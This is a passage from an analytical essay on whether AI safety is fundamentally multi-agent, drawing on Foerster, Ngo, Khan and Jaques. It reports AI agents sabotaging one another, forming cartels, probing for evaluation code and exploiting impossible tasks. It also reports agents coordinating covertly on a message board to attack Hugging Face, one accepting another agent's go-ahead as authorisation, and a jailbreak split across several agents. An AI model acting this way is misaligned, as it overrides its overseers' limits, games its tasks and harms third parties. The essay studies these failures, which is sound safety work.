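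The idea is attractive because it would prevent a code from forming, so nobody would have to detect and decipher one later. But it does not carry over directly from Hanabi, where the rules guarantee that a hint is true, because no rule guarantees that a sentence is true. A language model that treated past messages as random words would ignore them, just as Bob ignores the light, because even the literal meaning of "GDP" is a convention. Developers would therefore have to start from a model that uses words in their ordinary sense, which the mathematics allows, and they would need some way to check that the model does so. Even then, the method would not stop two systems from agreeing on something harmful in plain English.

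Foerster's group has not yet tried adapting the principles of Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning to language-model training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026), which Foerster co-authored, lists this as future work.

### Does human text already supply the conventions?

Foerster's agents started from nothing, so they had to invent their conventions. A language model was trained on an enormous amount of text about how people cooperate and what they usually mean, so it may already have the conventions it needs to coordinate with an unfamiliar partner.

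Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, raised an early version of this objection in his Alignment Newsletter when the Cooperative AI Foundation was new. He was commenting on an article by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, not on Foerster. The article promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning as a way to make AI systems cooperate with each other. Shah called this "plausible but not obvious" and thought it might be better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to adjust it to be cooperative.

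In 2023, Foerster conceded that training on human text had been the faster route to human-level skills. He now wants to start from language models and study what interaction adds. But his concession was about ability, and it does not settle whether such models can work with unfamiliar partners.

Some recent evidence favours the objection. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models at Hanabi. Teams that mixed a weaker and a stronger model scored between what each model achieved with copies of itself. There was nothing like the collapse from 24 points to 2.5. However, the best models averaged only about 15 points, and teams kept their points after losing all their lives, which makes failures look milder than in Foerster's studies.

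In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose the same answer as an unseen partner on questions with several possible answers. The models often did as well as people or better. They did worse on one of the two main question sets, where the obvious answer depended on culture. Asking them to choose the most culturally relevant option closed the gap. More reasoning did not help.

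Hayler and colleagues had much less success when they gave language models the cat-and-dog game. They told the models to aim for a high score with independently developed partners. Removing the barrier guarantees 5 points, but most pairings of different models scored well below that. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "light on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 reasoned that it naturally meant dog. When five leading models each wrote a program to play both roles, the programs averaged 9.75 points with themselves and −0.51 with programs from other models.

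Human text contributed to the failure by supplying too many conventions. Some programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they matched "on" with cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they matched "off" with cat. In a variant of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another carried a big red arrow. Either rule would work if everyone followed it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six trials and Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff.

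Newer models are not consistently better. Playing Alice, Claude Opus 5 never removed the barrier at its lowest reasoning setting but removed it 74% of the time at its highest. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11% of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues tested these newer models only on this game, so the results are weak evidence of how they would coordinate in more complex situations.

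Working with people is a separate difficulty. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. It reported that people learn to form conventions with other people, and models with other models, but that people and models don't learn to form them with each other.

The objection is therefore about half right. Pretraining gives models a large shared stock of conventions and seems to prevent the worst failures of agents trained from scratch. It does not ensure that two models pick the same convention, or that they notice when they have none in common. More cooperativeness would not have helped in the cat-and-dog game either, since both players already wanted the same outcome. Where interests do conflict, training can make models less cooperative, as it did when Piche and colleagues trained each language model on its own reward.

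The most effective remedy so far combines the two approaches. Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to each model's prompt, telling it to avoid actions that rely on arbitrary conventions. Every pairing of the four models they then tested scored exactly 5 in the cat-and-dog game. The principle comes from Foerster's line of research, but applying it took no multi-agent training, which is closer to what Shah had in mind. The instruction can make models too cautious, however. In a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a code, Grok 4.1 Fast, paired with a copy of itself, averaged 95.8 points without the instruction and 50 with it. Competing developers would also still have to agree on the text of the instruction, just as they would have to agree on a training method to benefit fully from Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning.

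## Whether aligning each system separately is enough

Most work on AI safety concerns one system at a time, and there is a good argument for that. Suppose every powerful AI system reliably does what its principals (the people or organisations it acts for) want. The principals can tell their systems to cooperate, and systems that capable should be good at anticipating a prisoner's dilemma, drafting an agreement and checking that the other side keeps it. Any remaining conflict is between people, who already have contracts, courts and treaties. If instead one powerful system pursues a goal its principals do not share, it is dangerous even if it never meets another AI system, and research on how AI systems interact will not fix that.

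The case that aligning each system separately is enough is weakest where it relies on principals telling their systems to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the bad outcome arises because each player faithfully serves its own side. A principal who orders its system to cooperate unconditionally gets the worst outcome if the other side defects, so the order only makes sense with some assurance about what the other system will do. Aligned systems might help their principals get that assurance, but alignment does not guarantee it.

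### Safe alone, harmful together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) develops this objection at length. Foerster is one of its 44 authors, which does not mean he endorses every claim in it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue that aligned agents can still end up in conflict if the people they serve have diverging interests. Errors that are acceptable in one agent can also compound across a network, and a group can have dangerous abilities or goals that none of its members has. They sort multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

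Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. The programs that language models wrote for the cat-and-dog game are a small example, since each did well with a copy of itself but badly with programs from other models.

Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude agents into a shared codebase and told them to convert it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

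Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it, as in a market that depends on competition. Anderson's example is Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market in which Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels.

Hammond and colleagues see seven risk factors behind such failures: selection pressures, network effects, information asymmetries, emergent agency, destabilising dynamics, weaknesses in multi-agent security, and problems of commitment and trust.

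A defender of the single-agent view can point out that better training of each agent could remove some of these problems. Someone who asks for code in a particular language does not want malware, so an agent that understood its principal would have stopped and asked. Anthropic traced the cartels to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the cartels disappeared when it left that training out of a later model. But an evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would probably not have found either problem.

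Anderson describes a case that is harder to reconcile with the single-agent view. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents then carried out. An agent that sees only one such piece has little reason to refuse. The harmful intention came from people, and the Claude agent that divided up the work could in principle have recognised it. But each agent that carried out a piece could behave acceptably by any test applied to a single conversation, while the agents together did serious harm.

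### Ngo's doubt and Khan's answer

No critic appears to have answered Foerster by name. The most useful doubts come from the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, he separates four claims about training artificial general intelligence (AGI) from four about deploying it. The training claims are that developers are likely to build AGI by training agents together, that this is an especially dangerous way to build it, that standard safety techniques will not work in that setting, and that it makes new ones possible. The deployment claims are that the first AGIs will enter a world full of nearly equal systems, that developers will deploy them as collectives, that poor coordination among them is a major source of existential risk, and that conflict among them could cause large-scale suffering.

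Ngo thought all eight worth investigating but doubted the claim about coordination. He had seen "little compelling explanation" of why interactions among many aligned AIs might be catastrophic. Critch, whom Ngo cites for the claim, pointed to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which he attributed to competing trading algorithms. A commenter found that example weak and suggested times when states nearly started a nuclear war. That comparison is better because each government was trying to protect its own side, and the danger came from the relationship between them.

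Another commenter replied that all four claims about deployment are reasons for AI governance to consider multiple systems, but not for technical alignment research to change. By alignment, the commenter meant making sure that your AI system is not working against you. Ngo answered that you might be confident of this for one system but not for 1,000 copies working together, though he then conceded much of the point. The dispute is partly about what "alignment" means. Under the commenter's definition, two aligned systems that defect against each other are not an alignment failure. But Foerster's argument is about safety, and the result can still be unsafe.

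Ngo's list also separates training from deployment, while Foerster argues that deployed systems go on learning from one another. Akbir Khan, another author of the 2025 report, builds on that idea in a post written with criticism from Robert Kirk. Khan argues that complementary problems would remain even if researchers solved single-agent alignment. He compares a newly deployed system to a child who starts school with exactly its parents' values. Its parents must keep it aligned in a class of 30, where the other pupils are learning too.

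Khan first describes existing problems that get harder when agents interact. Developers searching for inputs that make a system misbehave must search over every combination of world state and other agents' behaviour. Researchers trying to read a model's internal workings must also interpret messages between agents, even though they may see only one side of the conversation.

He then turns to new problems. In games where interests partly conflict, learners tend to get stuck in mutual defection, and human supervisors may not know which cooperative outcome to aim for. Agents also copy successful neighbours. In Khan's example, a nearly aligned system sees another agent produce more energy by damaging the environment. The first system mistakes the other for a well-aligned expert and imitates it, and each then leads the other further from what people want. This could happen without retraining,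 because a language model's behaviour can change with the text it receives.

One objection is that a system that abandons its values after watching others behave badly was never properly aligned, and Khan's example begins with a system that is only "nearly" aligned. But if alignment has to last while a system learns alongside other learners, developers must test it under those conditions, which is most of what Khan wants. His argument also assumes that many comparable systems will improve over months or years by learning in the real world. It would be much weaker if one system pulled far ahead or if developers stopped training on data from deployment.

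### What "fundamentally multi-agent" could mean

The statement that AI safety is fundamentally multi-agent could mean that interaction adds problems to those of a single system, or that it makes the single-system problems harder. On the most ambitious reading, interaction is the core of safety, and aligning one system is a special case or a side issue.

Foerster's statements clearly support the claim that interaction adds problems, since mutual defection and private signals exist only between agents. They also give some support to the claim that interaction makes old problems harder. His group showed that an outsider can corrupt a learner through meaningless bits of its input. Hammond and colleagues add that a growing number of proposals for safer AI use one AI system to check another, and that such schemes fail if the two collude.

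In the sources discussed here, Foerster does not claim that interaction is the core of safety. He did tell TalkRL that the coexistence of learning systems "fundamentally and radically changes what the relevant state of the environment is", but that describes what a learner has to take into account and does not rank the dangers of AI. He also treats a single system with too much power or the wrong goal as a danger in its own right, both in preferring narrow policies to large language models in some devices and in his 2025 paper with Weston.

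### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards, intending the agents to work in isolation. METR, an outside evaluation group, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

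According to METR, the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

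Agents also weakened each other's restraint. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

But the motive came largely from each agent's own training and task. The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board belonged to a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. It also found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code during an earlier training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that some of them received positive rewards after using such unintended methods.

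Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so those who joined may have been unusually easy to persuade. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part.

Measures aimed at individual agents might also have prevented the attack. In later tests, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on the original tests.

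Training therefore seems to explain why the agents tried to cheat, and interaction helps to explain how far they got. These explanations overlap, because OpenAI believes that training agents to work in teams led to the unauthorised communication. It is also unclear how much working as a group contributed to the result. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. He expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed and the ability to combine discoveries are more important.

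The incident does not resolve Ngo's doubt, because these agents were misaligned before they met. It also looks different from the failure in Foerster's experiments, where naive learners defect when they should cooperate. OpenAI's agents cooperated when they should have worked alone. They did not always coordinate well, and the attack could have been worse if they had. One agent complained that other agents' constant updates were blocking its group's queue and that they had ignored requests to pause.

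Foerster's worry about hidden communication comes closest to what happened. But investigators could read the messages once they knew where to look, so a method that restricted agents to literal meanings would not have stopped the messages. OpenAI's remedy includes training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Developers can train each model individually to do this, but they have to put it in situations with other agents.

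Anderson also reports a case outside OpenAI, in which the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

### Users as the other agents

In her 2026 talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Natasha Jaques uses almost the same slogan to make a different argument. She attributes problems such as bomb-making instructions and manipulation to training that treats the user as a fixed part of the environment. But users adapt. Someone whose request fails will try another wording, so a model that resists past attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

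Jaques proposes training an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that the attacks change as the defence improves. According to the summary of *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), this reduced harmful outputs by 95% while refusals rose by 5%. In theory, a defender that reaches a Nash equilibrium can handle any attack safely, but this guarantee depends on how close training comes to the equilibrium. The attacker and defender have opposed interests, so the setup resembles the two-player case that Foerster considers easy to specify.

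Jaques and Foerster agree that people learn from the systems they use, as the cyclist in Foerster's example learned from Waymo's cars. But Jaques's method produces one safer model, so it is still single-agent alignment, even though it uses multi-agent techniques. It does not address what happens when two companies' models interact and each serves its own user well.

Funders have begun to support work on that question. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Google DeepMind announced a funding call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org. The call covers realistic test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems, and methods of oversight. Google DeepMind says it is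 funding this work partly because most safety evaluations examine models in isolation.

Rohin Shah, who had been lukewarm about multi-agent reinforcement learning as a route to cooperative AI, now directs the company's AGI safety and alignment research. Will Douglas Heaven reported Shah's view that agents create a whole new class of risk when they act without human oversight and follow other agents' instructions. In the attack a few weeks later, for example, the hesitant agent accepted a go-ahead from another agent.

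### Open science and decentralised development

Foerster's own long-term remedy is openness. When Cashin-Garbutt asked him in January 2025 about the safety of his lab's methods, he granted that someone could use its algorithms for "nefarious purposes", but proposed publishing everything so that people who work on cyber defence can see it too. He called this "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term", because it draws on the collective intelligence of many scientists. He also objected to power accumulating in companies that keep their models closed. According to the episode description of *ImageNet Moment for Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), he favours open-source AI as a way to develop the technology responsibly and without centralised control.

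The main objection is misuse. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Elizabeth Seger said that closed development leaves power with a few companies, while open release could put highly capable systems in the hands of malicious people. She rejects a choice between fully open and fully closed systems. Asawa and Gonzalez also reject it in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. They want decentralised innovation without letting powerful open models spread unsupervised.

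*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) responds to this objection. Foerster is its last-named author, though not every author holds every view in the paper. Eiras and colleagues concede that nobody can recall an open model or force its users to install a safer version. They reply that people can also make closed models produce harmful content, and that open models let outside researchers study how a model works and build safeguards. They expect attackers to lose interest in old open models as better closed models appear and are supervised more closely. For the long term, they argue that open release would help alignment research, preserve a balance of power and support decentralised ways of coordinating.

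Part of this reply is now out of date. In 2024, Eiras and colleagues wrote that existing models were too limited for catastrophic risks to be a substantial concern. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that open-source models would soon match the abilities its agents had used against Hugging Face. The standard instructions and software that made OpenAI's models much less dangerous are also layers around the model, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove such layers. The case for outside scrutiny has become stronger, since METR's investigation depended on OpenAI's willingness to share more than a thousand transcripts.

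Foerster's remedy also fits poorly with his diagnosis. He says the task is easiest to specify when one party controls every agent on a team. If each developer has one system, three developers create three pairs of systems that may meet, and 30 developers create 435. Each new developer adds partners whose policies the others do not control and makes it harder for everyone to agree on a training method such as Other-Play.

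Concentration is also risky because copies of one model can all fail in the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a single company. More developers might bring more variety, but only if they do not all build on the same open model.

Openness and decentralisation also have different effects. Having more developers creates difficulties, and publishing models eases some of them. Developers can test their own systems against a published model before the two interact in the world. LOLA would also become more practical, because it normally needs the other agent's parameters. But a developer who wants to exploit a published model can practise against it as many times as necessary.
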